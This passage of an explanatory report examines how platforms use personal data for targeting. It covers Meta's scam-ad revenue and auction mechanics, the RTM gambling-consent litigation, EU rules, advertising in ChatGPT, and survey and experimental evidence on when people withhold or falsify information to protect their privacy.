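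An experiment that reports only the average effect of using personal data can miss a large effect on a few people. If personal data made no difference to 95% of people and moved the other 5% by ten points, the average gain would be only half a point. Those few people matter most for manipulation, because they may be the ones with a weakness to exploit. Findings about political persuasion may also not apply to shopping, since a platform can use personal data to pick a product that someone is already inclined to buy, while a persuader with an assigned political position has to defend it to everyone.

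Studies of short political advertisements do find an advantage from matching them to people's personalities. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) used advertisements that British users had seen on Facebook. A language model estimated how much each would appeal to people high in openness. In a pilot, 565 people each saw five advertisements that matched their personality and five that did not, and half the participants got a pop-up warning before the matched ones. The warning did not significantly reduce the advertisements' persuasiveness, and three further studies led to the conclusion that such warnings do not eliminate the advantage of matching.

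Participants in this line of research rate how persuasive they find an advertisement, but these ratings don't show whether it persuaded them. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024) used such ratings in four studies and defends them by citing a meta-analysis in which they had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. That correlation is moderate, so a small advantage in ratings may mean a smaller one in votes.

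If matched advertisements remain more persuasive after people are warned about the targeting, their advantage does not depend on keeping the targeting secret, and people may prefer messages that suit them. But a general warning does not tell people which trait the advertiser inferred, so some of the influence remains hidden.

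## What is known of targeting in deployed advertising systems

Outsiders rarely see how companies use personal data in the advertising systems they run. Most of what they know comes from leaked documents, lawsuits, published policies, and comparisons of what different users see.

### Meta's revenue from scams

In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that about 10% of the company's revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Reuters published the figure in November 2025 in an investigation based on internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the investigation. The total includes advertisements for illegal casinos and banned medical products. Advertisements with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, and users saw an estimated 15 billion of them a day.

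Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, but the company bans an advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. If the software rates 1,000 advertisers at 90% and its estimates are accurate, 900 of them are fraudsters, and Meta lets all 1,000 continue. A 95% threshold makes sense only if wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as letting 19 fraudulent ones stay. Meta does charge higher prices to suspected fraudsters it doesn't ban.

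Revenue also influenced how Meta enforced its advertising rules. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vets suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue. Some high-spending advertisers could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned advertisements' share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%.

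Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% projection "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give the lower figure that Meta later calculated. He said the 0.15% was not a hard limit and the China team had always been temporary. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

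A fall in scam reports is encouraging, but people may also stop reporting if nothing happens when they do. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages.

Leaked documents like these are good evidence of what Meta's staff believed and which options they considered, because the staff weren't writing for the public. They are weaker evidence of the true amount of fraud, because the estimates were rough and outsiders can't check whether other documents would lead to a different conclusion.

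### How predicting clicks concentrates scams

The documents also note that people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system tries to match advertisements to people's interests. This can happen without anyone at Meta wanting to find gullible people. When someone clicks on an advertisement for a fake investment scheme, the system raises its estimate of how likely they are to click on similar advertisements, which then win more auctions for space on their screen. This gives them more chances to click, and each click raises the estimate again. The same process shows more shoe advertisements to people who click on advertisements for running shoes.

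Meta charges suspected fraudsters more to advertise, a practice it calls "penalty bids". This makes scam advertisements less competitive but may not protect the people most likely to click on them. Suppose a scammer bids $2 per click against a shoe shop whose advertisement scores $0.010 for every viewer. Both have the same quality score, and the penalty cuts the value of the scammer's bid to $1. The scam advertisement still wins the auction for any viewer with more than a 1% chance of clicking on it.

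| Viewer | Predicted chance of clicking on the scam | Scam's score without penalty | Scam's score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe | 0.2% | $0.004 | $0.002 |
| Ana | 0.8% | $0.016 | $0.008 |
| Ben | 3% | $0.060 | $0.030 |

Without the penalty, the scam ad beats the shoe shop's ad for both Ana and Ben. With it, Ana sees the shoe ad but Ben still sees the scam ad, and Meta earns more from him because the lowest winning bid rises from 33 to 67 cents per click.

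Meta sold fewer scam advertisements after introducing the penalty but charged more for each, which made up for some of the lost revenue. Stone said that in testing, scam reports fell and total advertising revenue fell slightly. That suggests the penalty does some good on average, but an average can't show whether people like Ben are any safer. Meta could weaken the loop by not counting clicks on suspected scams as signs of interest.

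A system that learns which users respond to fraudulent ads and shows them more of those ads fits the definition of manipulation. But the published documents don't show how many more scams these users see or how much more money they lose. Some users may click out of curiosity and never pay anything.

### The gambler and the betting company

A British court case shows in more detail how one company used one person's data. The claimant, identified as RTM, gambled compulsively with Sky Betting and Gaming. The Guardian reports that he lost £46,000 and that the company sent him at least 1,389 marketing emails in 2017 and 2018, nearly two a day. He sued, arguing that the company had used his data without valid consent and that its marketing had made him gamble and lose more.

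The lawsuit forced the company to disclose records that customers don't normally see. The company held about 500 pieces of behavioural data on each customer it tracked and updated them continuously, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*. One of its models, described in Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling*, predicted which of the customers who bet outside matches would also bet during them. The marketing team could then encourage the most likely customers to bet during matches. Customers' responses to the marketing went back into the models.

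The models classed RTM as a "high-value" customer. The company had a separate system for stopping marketing to people at risk, but its financial triggers were too high for a man of RTM's modest means to reach, even when he was gambling all the money he could get. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk.

This resembles the earlier example of a player who receives offers of free credit after a loss. RTM could see the offers, but the trial judge accepted that RTM was astonished to learn how the company had used his behaviour to choose them. The company need not have intended to exploit an addiction, because a model used to find people who will respond to gambling offers will tend to select people who struggle to refuse them.

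### What counts as consent

In January 2025, the High Court ruled that the company had acted unlawfully because RTM had not validly consented. *Gambling with Consent* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) explains that he had clicked buttons such as "accept and close" without reading the terms or thinking about what he was agreeing to. The judge considered his state of mind, whether his choice was autonomous, and whether the company could prove that he had consented. She accepted that he had the legal capacity to consent and may have craved the marketing, but found that his addiction had impaired his choice too much for his consent to count as freely given.

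The Court of Appeal reversed this ruling in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* in April 2026. It held that consent depends on what a person communicates, not on what is in their mind. The company must prove that the customer signified agreement by an action, such as ticking a box, and that this agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. These qualities are judged by outward facts, such as how the company presented the choice.

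Suppose Ana and Ben tick the same clearly worded box to receive betting offers. Ana wants a discount, while Ben is desperate to win back his rent and would tick anything to keep playing. Ana's consent is valid under both the High Court's test and the Court of Appeal's. Ben's is valid under the Court of Appeal's test but may not be under the High Court's.

The courts disagreed mainly about who should bear the risk that a customer, like Ben, has a hidden vulnerability. The High Court put it on the company because the company chooses to send marketing and could reduce the risk by sending less. The Court of Appeal thought this impractical. Lopez (2026) explains in *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers* that even a careful company could never be sure that a customer had no hidden vulnerability, and that sellers of alcohol would face the same problem.

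The judges also held that a company's knowledge of a customer's addiction is irrelevant to whether the customer consented, although the betting company and the data protection regulator had both argued otherwise. Such knowledge may still matter because companies have a separate legal duty to use personal data fairly even when they have consent, as Leiu points out in *RTM v Bonne Terre*. Sending Ben offers might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that he could not control his gambling.

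RTM's claim that the company used his data unfairly still has to go to trial, and the question of consent isn't settled either. In September 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave him permission to appeal on some of his grounds. The court's case page for *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists whether consent has a subjective element among the issues he has raised, but doesn't specify which grounds the court allowed.

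No court has decided whether the marketing made RTM lose more money, because the High Court left damages for a later hearing and the Court of Appeal then overturned the ruling on liability. The effect would be hard to work out from his records alone, because the company sent more marketing to people who gambled heavily, so emails and losses would rise together even if the emails had no effect. A court could hear evidence about what RTM did after particular offers, but measuring the effect on customers in general would require withholding marketing from some of them at random.

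The trial evidence is valuable because the company had to disclose records and its witnesses had to answer questions. But it concerns one unusually heavy gambler, so it can't show how many other customers the company treated the same way. The events also took place several years ago, and the judge stressed that the industry had since changed its practices. The Court of Appeal later rejected her finding that the company had used cookies, small files that track people's browsing, to send him personalised marketing.

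### Legal limits in the European Union

The rules on consent in RTM's case come largely from EU law, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta's interest in financing its social network through personalised advertising did not justify using people's data without their consent. People can also object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling, and the company must then stop.

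Some kinds of targeting are illegal even with the user's consent. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms may not show people advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as data about their health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. They also may not show advertisements based on profiling to anyone they are reasonably certain is a child. These bans apply to platforms that publish other people's content, such as social networks and marketplaces, so they wouldn't cover a betting company's emails to its own customers.

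The Digital Markets Act also requires the largest technology companies to get consent before combining personal data from different services, and to offer an equivalent, less personalised service to people who refuse. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between accepting personalised advertising and paying for a subscription. In December 2025, the Commission announced that Meta would let EU users choose advertisements based on less of their data, starting in January 2026.

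The EU's AI Act comes closest to banning manipulation itself. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so a company could break this rule without meaning to. But a regulator would have to show that the system exploited one of these vulnerabilities and that the harm was serious. It is debatable whether a compulsion to gamble counts as a disability.

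Rules about sensitive data are harder to apply to a system that predicts clicks directly. The Court of Justice has held that data can be sensitive if they reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, so a platform can't avoid these rules just by inferring someone's sexual orientation from their likes. But a model may learn, without labelling anyone an addict, that people with a certain pattern of late-night activity click on gambling offers. Regulators would then have to decide whether the platform had used data about those people's health.

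### Advertising in ChatGPT

European law also affects which parts of a person's chatbot history can influence the advertisements they see. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By August it had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan see the advertisements, usually below an answer. OpenAI says the advertisements don't influence the answers.

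OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the system considers the current conversation when choosing advertisements, even if the user has turned personalisation off. A user who asks about recipes, for instance, might see an advertisement for meal kits. The system can also use earlier chats, stored memories, and the user's past reactions to advertisements, but only if personalisation is on.

The news report *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) said that advertisements did not yet use past chats or memories, and that people would have to opt in before they did. This doesn't fit the United States, where OpenAI has said since February that it uses past chats. But it matches OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which requires consent for personalised advertisements in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland,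 Liechtenstein and Norway). People who refuse can still get generic ones based on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device.

| Where the user lives | Current chat | Past chats and memory | Information from advertisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Used | Used if personalisation and the memory settings are on | May be used |
| Britain | Used | Only with consent | Only with consent |
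| European Economic Area and Switzerland | Used wherever advertisements run | Not available at first | Not available at first |

The last column includes records of what people have bought from advertisers. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reports that OpenAI first stated in its US privacy policy in April that it receives such records. At the time, OpenAI was aiming for $2.4 billion in advertising revenue in 2026.

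*ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (Cox, 2026) reported in October that advertisers can also reach particular people by uploading their phone numbers or email addresses. A shop could upload a list of past customers, and OpenAI could show the shop's advertisements to those who use ChatGPT. Such lists are common in online advertising, but Cox doubts that most users realise someone may have uploaded their number.

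OpenAI's help page mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" but does not explain the lists of email addresses that advertisers upload. OpenAI could use these lists and still keep its promise not to give advertisers anyone's email address, because the advertisers already have the addresses. In Europe, the privacy policy treats using advertisers' information to choose advertisements as personalised advertising, so using uploaded lists should require consent there too.

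These lists differ from the phone contacts that users can upload to find friends. OpenAI also gives marketing partners coded versions of users' email addresses and phone numbers to advertise its own products on other sites, unless users opt out.

OpenAI doesn't allow advertisements near conversations about sensitive topics such as personal health, mental health and politics. But this rule alone doesn't stop an earlier conversation from influencing an advertisement in a later, unrelated one. A single message can also reveal a weakness, even without the person's history. If someone asks how to cover the rent until payday, an advertisement for an expensive loan could exploit their urgent need. This could happen even under the European rules for generic advertising, although OpenAI says that financial advertisers must meet strict criteria.

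A company's published policies show what it says it may do, and regulators can hold it to them, but the policies don't show how much each kind of data matters or what the system has learned to predict. In March, OpenAI reported that advertising had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. Measures of trust can miss manipulation, though, because people who don't notice it have no reason to trust the chatbot less.

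### Comparing advertisements with the alternatives

Auditors can study the results of targeting without access to a company's models or documents. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues, for example, compared targeted advertisements that people had received with search results. In *If It's Advertised to You Online, You Probably Shouldn't Buy It* (2023), the journalist Julia Angwin reported their results for nearly 500 people. The advertised products cost roughly 10% more on average than identical products found through a web search. The sellers were also more than twice as likely to be of low quality, judged by their ratings from the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles complaints about companies.

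Whether an advertisement harms a shopper depends on what she would otherwise have done. Suppose Ana sees an advertisement for a $44 lamp that she could have found elsewhere for $40. If she was already planning to buy that lamp, the advertisement may cost her $4. If she would never have known about it and values it at $60, she gains $16 by buying it, though she would have gained $20 by searching first. If the seller is unreliable and the lamp never arrives, she may lose the full $44.

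The comparison is good evidence that a targeted advertisement is not usually the best deal available. It can't show that personal data caused the difference, since the same sellers might offer equally poor deals in untargeted advertisements. To isolate the effect of the data, auditors would have to compare the deals similar people receive with and without targeting.

### Facebook users who see no advertisements

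Since 2013, Facebook has shown no advertisements to a random 0.5% of its users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) compares this group with ordinary users to test whether advertising makes people worse off overall. The researchers asked 53,166 people from the two groups how much money they would want in exchange for giving up Facebook for a month. Some participants were actually paid to give it up, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

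The researchers found no significant difference between people who saw advertisements and people who never saw them in how much they valued Facebook. The median user wanted about $32 to give up Facebook for a month, and the study was large enough to detect a difference of about $3.18, or 10%. Either advertisements bother the typical user very little, or their benefits, such as helping people find products, roughly cancel out the annoyance.

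This is strong evidence against the idea that advertising makes Facebook much less valuable to most of its users. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which might make readers cautious, but the random assignment and the study's size are strengths. The people without advertisements also had years to get used to the difference, whereas most advertising experiments last days or weeks.

The result is much less informative about manipulation. The survey measured how much people valued Facebook, which may not reflect what they lost through its advertisements. Someone who bought a worthless product might blame the seller rather than Facebook, or never realise that anything better was available. The experiment also removed all advertisements, so it can't separate the effect of using personal data from the effect of advertising in general.

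The median can also hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose 1% of users each lose $5,000 a year to scams they saw on Facebook, and the others lose nothing. The average loss is more than $4 per user per month, but the median loss is zero. Even if all the victims decided Facebook was worthless to them, the median value users place on it would barely change.

Meta's group of users who see no advertisements could also help answer this question. If people in that group lose less money to fraud than other users, the difference would measure the damage done by scam advertisements, including those that victims never connected with Facebook. The researchers would need to examine total losses, not just the median, using data from banks or fraud reports as well as from Meta.

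## What people say about lying and withholding to protect privacy

In a late 2012 survey, about 92% of American adults indicated that they sometimes withhold or falsify information that websites ask for. Hodder and Churchill (2013) ran the survey for Customer Commons, a non-profit that sides with individuals against companies that collect their data. The 92% includes much milder behaviour than lying, and very little of it concerns tastes, so the figure doesn't show that people hide their tastes often enough to cause serious problems for recommender systems.

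### What the 92% counts

The figure includes everyone who did not claim always to give accurate information when asked. Such a person might lie, but might also leave a box blank, leave the site or decline to install an app. A separate question asked whether people had "ever made up and submitted incorrect information" to a website, service or mobile form. Lancelot Miltgen and Smith (2019), in *Falsifying and withholding*, reproduce the answers of 1,615 respondents, who could tick as many items as they liked:

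| False information ever given | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Phone number | 34% |
| Email address (including "spam" addresses) | 34% |
| Birthday | 34% |
| Name | 32% |
| Other identity information | 22% |
| Preferences | 16% |
| Employment | 14% |

The 16% figure is the closest these surveys come to measuring misreported preferences, but the answer option was only "incorrect preferences", which could cover false answers about either favourite films or how often someone wants a newsletter.

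The survey's stated margin of error of 2.5% accounts only for chance in who took part. Customer Commons acknowledged that the numbers were high, probably because many people had no other way to give feedback on the subject and used the survey to vent. More than a third of respondents added written comments.

About two-thirds of those who hid or falsified something said they were afraid of what the site or app would do with it. The comments mention spam, identity theft and unwanted sales calls, and one woman was afraid that companies selling her data would help an abusive former husband find her. These are not fears of having their preferences exploited, since none of these harms requires knowing a person's tastes, such as which films they like.

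### Why the estimates vary so widely

Rates of lying can vary widely within one survey, depending on which question and which respondents a reader picks. Van Kleek, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Self Curation, Social Partitioning, Escaping from Prejudice and Harassment*, collected 500 responses, mostly from heavy users of social media. They recruited at ComicCon and a web festival in London, and through Twitter, with help from an account with 191,000 followers. Nearly all of those who gave their age were between 18 and 25.

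Of the 134 people who answered the question "Have you ever told lies / 'untruths' online? Why?", about 75% admitted some deception. That share would fall to 20% if everyone who skipped the question had nothing to admit. Another question asked how often people lied on social media, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (often). Of the 387 who answered, 42% chose 1, 43% chose 2, and only four people chose 5. The share of liars is therefore 75% if it counts people who described a lie, 58% if it counts everyone who did not choose "never", and 15% if it counts only those who chose 3 or higher.

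The difference between "ever" and "usually" matters even more for a recommender system, which learns from every rating. The 16% who had ever given false preferences would have given the same survey answer whether they lied about one preference in a hundred or about every one. If everyone states the same number of preferences, 0.16% of all stated preferences would be false in the first case and 16% in the second.

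A lie about identity can also last much longer than a single false film rating, which counts for less as the person watches and rates more films. More than half of Hodder and Churchill's respondents said they had rarely or never corrected false information they had submitted, so an invented birthday may stay on file for years.

In Van Kleek and colleagues' survey, the most common reason for lying was to seem more interesting or attractive, followed by privacy. To protect their privacy, people most often falsified their age, name and location. One respondent gave false birthdays and hometowns on fetish sites to make the account harder to trace. The sites' records of what that person looked at could still be accurate. Lying about who they are may even let people be more honest about what they like. If so, a high rate of false names would be a poor guide to the rate of false preferences.

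Surveys about lying also depend on honest answers. Some people will be ashamed to admit lying, while others may exaggerate to make a point about companies they dislike. People who habitually invent answers on forms may do the same on a questionnaire, and the most private people may never start one. Only 39% of Van Kleek and colleagues' respondents gave their gender, though some may have skipped the question just because it was optional. The researchers also worried that people would not report protective habits so routine that they no longer thought of them as deception. For example, someone who never rates films about gambling, to protect their privacy, is unlikely to call that a lie.

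### When people lie instead of leaving a blank

People often lie because a form requires an answer. Van Kleek and colleagues' respondents described leaving information out where they could and inventing it where a site required it. According to a summary in *Truth or Dare* (Ramokapane, Misra and colleagues, 2021), *Privacy Lies* (Sannon, Bazarova and Cosley, 2018) found that people give false information to systems to get access to a service or avoid being left out. They also lie when they think badly of whoever is asking or see no need for the information. They usually don't lie if they have no reason to, or if they think lying is wrong or impractical.

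Lying also takes more effort than silence. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022), a literature review, notes that people who lie have to keep their stories consistent and may face social or legal trouble if someone catches them. Few recommender systems force anyone to rate a film, so a person who wants to hide a taste can usually just say nothing. People therefore probably withhold their tastes much more often than they misreport them, although none of these surveys compares the two.

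Lancelot Miltgen and Smith tried to separate what leads people to withhold from what leads them to falsify. They showed 168 members of a French online panel a form that appeared to come from their own mobile phone company. Half would get a personalised page with special offers for filling it in, and the other half would be entered in a lottery. The form had either five fields, such as name and email address, or twenty, including some about mobile preferences and behaviour. Participants then said whether they would have withheld the information or lied about at least one item, and rated the company's trustworthiness and the risks and benefits of answering.

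| | Association with withholding | Association with falsifying |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the company | −0.38 | −0.23 |
| Perceived risk | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Perceived benefit | −0.26 | −0.08 (could be chance) |

Each number is the difference in withholding or falsifying, in standard deviations, associated with scoring one standard deviation higher on trust, risk or benefit, with the other factors equal. People who saw more benefit in answering were less inclined to withhold but not clearly less inclined to lie. A company that offers a reward might therefore get more forms back without getting more truthful answers.

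That conclusion needs some care because people who saw benefits also tended to trust the company, and benefits did predict less lying when the researchers left trust out of the analysis. The experiment also didn't vary trust, so it can't show that trust makes people honest. Because of the panel's anonymity rules, participants said what they would do instead of entering real data.

Lancelot Miltgen and Smith also describe a real pizza delivery firm, under a false name, that asked customers for their birthdays so it could send each of them a coupon a week beforehand. A test of the system scheduled 43% of the coupons for Christmas Day, because so many customers had picked 1 January, the first date in the menus. Some may have been in a hurry, but most of those the firm interviewed said they were unsure what it might do with the date. Once the firm explained the coupons on the registration page,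 far fewer people gave 1 January. The explanation may have reassured them, but it also gave them a reason to tell the truth, since a false birthday would bring the coupon at the wrong time.

### What users of recommender systems say

Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioners Versus Users*, interviewed 20 users of a large Chinese platform that recommends restaurants, travel and other local services. Some did not want the platform to base recommendations on their income. One woman explained, "I am afraid it deliberately recommends something expensive to me".

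She feared that the platform would use what it knew about her to make her spend more. The worry about advertising and bad data depends on people having this fear. She resembles the shopper in Ichihashi's model, who hides her tastes to keep prices down. But she said only that she wanted the platform to leave her income out, not that she had lied about it or bought cheaper meals to look poorer.

She was also an algorithm researcher, so she knew more than most shoppers about what such a system could do. The study lists her among the users who were not very concerned about privacy on this platform because they thought little was at stake. A general questionnaire about privacy concern could easily have missed her fear.

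Users were more tolerant of records of their behaviour. One thought it acceptable for the platform to use her past activity because the aim was to improve her recommendations. Yet purchases and likes can reveal something about income, as Matz and colleagues' predictions from Facebook profiles showed. Some users knew that the platform could draw such conclusions and disliked it, while one dismissed them as "neither real nor true". People who think of income as private and clicks as harmless will guard their income but leave the platform with fairly accurate records of behaviour that can hint at it.

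In *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people recruited on Reddit, who said they used recommender systems for nearly five hours a day on average. Most did nothing about recommendations they disliked. Others deleted their history, switched to a second account or avoided clicking on things that might mislead the system. One person who had no cat tried not to search for cat food for a friend. Another picked the opposite of what the system suggested so that it would infer that they preferred MSNBC to Fox News.

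Nearly all of this was an attempt to get better recommendations. A few people mentioned privacy, including one who had turned off personalised advertising and data collection because they disliked "faceless organizations" gathering data. The interviewers asked how people responded to irrelevant or annoying recommendations, which would tend to bring out stories about steering the system. The study shows that both motives exist, but not how common either is. The researchers also point out that Reddit users are probably more technically skilled than most people.

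Mohallick and Özgöbek asked 100 people from 16 countries, mostly students and professionals, whether they would like a single profile covering films, music and news (*A Survey on Norwegian User's Perspective on Privacy in Recommender Systems*). About 53% said "not at all", but the figure fell to 36% if they trusted the provider. This suggests that distrust explains some of the refusals. Other people may have refused for more ordinary reasons, such as not wanting the news they read to affect which films are recommended to them.

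Brookings researchers (2017) asked people how they buy pairs of products, one embarrassing and one not, such as condoms and dental floss. Shopping online is equally convenient for both, so a difference in how people buy them points to privacy. A better survey of hidden tastes could use this method to distinguish privacy from laziness as a motive. It would ask how often people rate, search for or openly watch two equally popular films, one of them about gambling.

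### The privacy paradox

People often say that they care about privacy and then give their data away, which researchers call the privacy paradox. *The Perfect Storm* (2018), a review of the evidence, cites a survey in which 86% of Americans said they had taken steps to stay private online, and a study in which people would sell their browsing history for €7. Both findings can be true. The steps included clearing cookies, which takes seconds, and someone may sell their browsing history cheaply because they believe dozens of companies already have it.

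The review also describes a more telling study, which compared what the same people said and did. Researchers asked people what information they would disclose, then had market researchers request it from them twelve weeks later. Ramokapane and colleagues report that people disclosed more than they had said they would, however trustworthy the recipient was. If the same is true of Lancelot Miltgen and Smith's participants, they would withhold less from a real phone company than they claimed.

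*Why Johnny Fails to Protect his Privacy* (Gerber, Zimmermann and Volkamer) lists three explanations for the gap from earlier work: people don't know what could happen to their data, they judge that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the risks, or they don't know how to protect themselves. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, argues that people are acting consistently under uncertainty, since new risks may become apparent only after they have disclosed something. He sees this as an argument for a right to be forgotten, which lets people reconsider old disclosures.

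The situation may also influence whether people share data. They may assume that everyone else is comfortable sharing, even if many others privately object and make the same assumption. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. In *Data Privacy and Pluralistic Ignorance*, Rader (2023) studied the influence of such norms in an experiment with 746 people choosing whether to use technologies that infer undisclosed information. Researchers interviewed by Penn State say that small cues, such as a padlock icon or a trusted agency's logo, can also make people feel safe enough to hand over private information.

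These explanations have different consequences for recommendation data. Someone who would hide their tastes but doesn't know how is giving honest data for now, and may stop when the platform adds an easy privacy setting. Someone who has decided that good recommendations are worth the risks will probably keep giving honest data. People who weigh the risks this way would also be more willing to lie about their birthday, which usually does them no harm, than about their favourite films, which would make their own recommendations worse.

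Part of the paradox may also come from comparing a general attitude with a specific decision. *An Informed Model of Personal Information Release in Social Networking Sites* (2012) found that users' general inclination towards privacy did not predict whether they lied or withheld information. Lancelot Miltgen and Smith asked about the risk of answering one specific form, and found that this perceived risk predicted both. The studies differ in other ways, but a person can be relaxed about privacy in general and still refuse to tell a shop what they earn.

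The surveys of lying and the interviews with recommender users all predate ChatGPT, so their rates may not apply to chatbots. Chatbots have no compulsory birthday field where users might enter a false date, and a user who lies about a problem is likely to get useless advice. Chatbots can also encourage disclosure by seeming human. A researcher writing in IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, warns that a chatbot designed to resemble its user could create a false sense of familiarity and lead people to reveal more than they want to.

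## Experiments on when people answer truthfully

Surveys about lying rely on people's memory of lies they told months or years ago. In an experiment, researchers can ask for a piece of information and, seconds later, ask the person whether the answer was true. They can also randomly vary part of the request to see whether the answers change.

### Lies on a form for cheap film tickets

Ramokapane and colleagues paid 827 people to fill in what they described as a test form for buying discounted film tickets. Each person had to answer 20 questions, chosen at random from a set of 50 about details such as their favourite film, income and passport number. After each answer, they rated from 1 to 7 how truthful they had been, how uncomfortable the question made them, how relevant it seemed to buying film tickets, and how hard they had to think.

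The researchers counted an answer as untruthful if the person rated it below 4 for truthfulness. By this measure, 2,382 of the 16,540 answers (14.4%) were untruthful, but the rate varied greatly between questions.

| Question | Untruthful answers |
|---|---|
| Last four digits of payment card | 73.6% |
| Passport number | 66.3% |
| Phone number | 54.2% |
| Personal email address | 41.1% |
| Annual income | 14.6% |
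| Serious illnesses | 7.8% |
| Favourite song | 4.8% |
| Sexual orientation | 3.2% |
| Politics | 1.8% |
| Favourite film | 1.8% |
| Favourite film genre | 1.0% |

Four of the 50 questions produced more than a third of the untruthful answers. They asked for card digits and for passport, social security and phone numbers, which a film recommender doesn't need. Only 3.2% of the answers (53 of 1,642) were untruthful for the five questions about a favourite film, genre, song, actor or director.

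That figure is probably a better estimate than 14.4% of how often people misreport their tastes on a form. It may still be too low for a real platform, because nothing in the study suggested that anyone would use the answers for advertising. Someone with several favourites can also name the least revealing one without lying. But the figure may instead be too high, because naming a false favourite had no consequences in the study, whereas on a real platform it would lead to worse recommendations.

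### Discomfort and general privacy concern

The researchers also measured general privacy concern with a standard questionnaire. It covers how much people mind companies collecting their data, how much they want to control it, and how much they want to know about its use. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how each factor was related to truthfulness, holding the others constant.

| Factor, on a seven-point scale | Coefficient |
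|---|---|
| Discomfort with the question | −0.447 |
| Effort of answering | −0.101 |
| Relevance to buying tickets | 0.052 |
| General concern about knowing how companies use data | −0.048 |
| General concern about control | 0.035 |
| General concern about collection | 0.000 |

Each coefficient is the change in the logarithm of the odds of a more truthful answer when the factor rises by one point. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of answering truthfully when a question doesn't bother her at all. If it made her as uncomfortable as possible, which is six points higher, her chance would fall to about 57% under the model. A six-point difference on the most influential of the three measures of general concern would change her chance by less than two percentage points.

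General privacy concern may matter more than the paper's regressions suggest, because both hold discomfort constant and concern may work through discomfort. If Ben lies about his income because the question makes him uncomfortable, and it makes him uncomfortable because he worries about privacy, then his concern led to the lie. The regressions would still attribute the lie to discomfort alone. Estimating the total effect of concern would require leaving discomfort out of the regression.

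Discomfort may not be a simple cause of lying either. People rated their discomfort after answering, so lying may have made some of them uncomfortable, and others may have exaggerated their discomfort to excuse the lie. Much of the pattern also reflects the large difference between passport numbers and film genres. People may dislike giving out a passport number because they fear fraud, which has little to do with the fear that a platform will exploit their tastes.

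Ramokapane and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model to predict whether an answer was truthful. It was right 89.7% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing "truthful", which would have been right 85.6% of the time. The model did rank answers well, with an AUC of 0.90, but it needed data on how uncomfortable each person felt, which an ordinary web form doesn't collect.

### False answers that look real

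Some people typed nonsense such as "qwerty". Some used their answer to refuse, for example by giving their email address as "notproviding@email.com". Others told part of the truth, such as their city instead of their street address. The most common strategy was to give a completely false answer in the right format, as one person did by listing "Elvish and Vulcanian" as the languages they spoke.

About a fifth of the untruthful answers were refusals of this kind, so only about 12% of all answers were false or meaningless. People often falsified only part of an answer. Of the 51 untruthful dates of birth, 21 had the right year but the wrong day or month, and the most common substitute was 1 January, the date that many of the pizza firm's customers chose.

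A company can delete an answer like "qwerty", and it can estimate someone's age from a correct birth year. False answers about taste are harder to detect, because people who lied about their favourite genre named a real one. Checks that reject badly formed answers may not help much, since most people who had to enter a valid email address made one up.

Ramokapane and colleagues made every question compulsory to see what people do when they would rather not answer. Most recommender systems, by contrast, let people skip a rating. In this experiment, 14.9% of people gave a false date of birth, compared with fewer than 1% in an earlier study the researchers cite, where people could decline to give one. The two studies differ in other ways, but a gap that large suggests that compulsory questions caused many of the lies.

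The truthfulness ratings have weaknesses too. Asking people how truthful they had been may have implied that lying was acceptable, which would raise the reported rate of lying, while embarrassment would lower it, as in the surveys. The researchers could check some answers, such as ages, against what participants had told the recruitment site, but not others, such as favourite films.

### Crowdworkers who told strangers almost everything

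Hanson, Wei and colleagues, in *Taking Data Out of Context to Hyper-Personalize Ads* (2020), tested whether people become less open after an advertisement misuses their data. Most of their participants were crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. The experiment had several stages:

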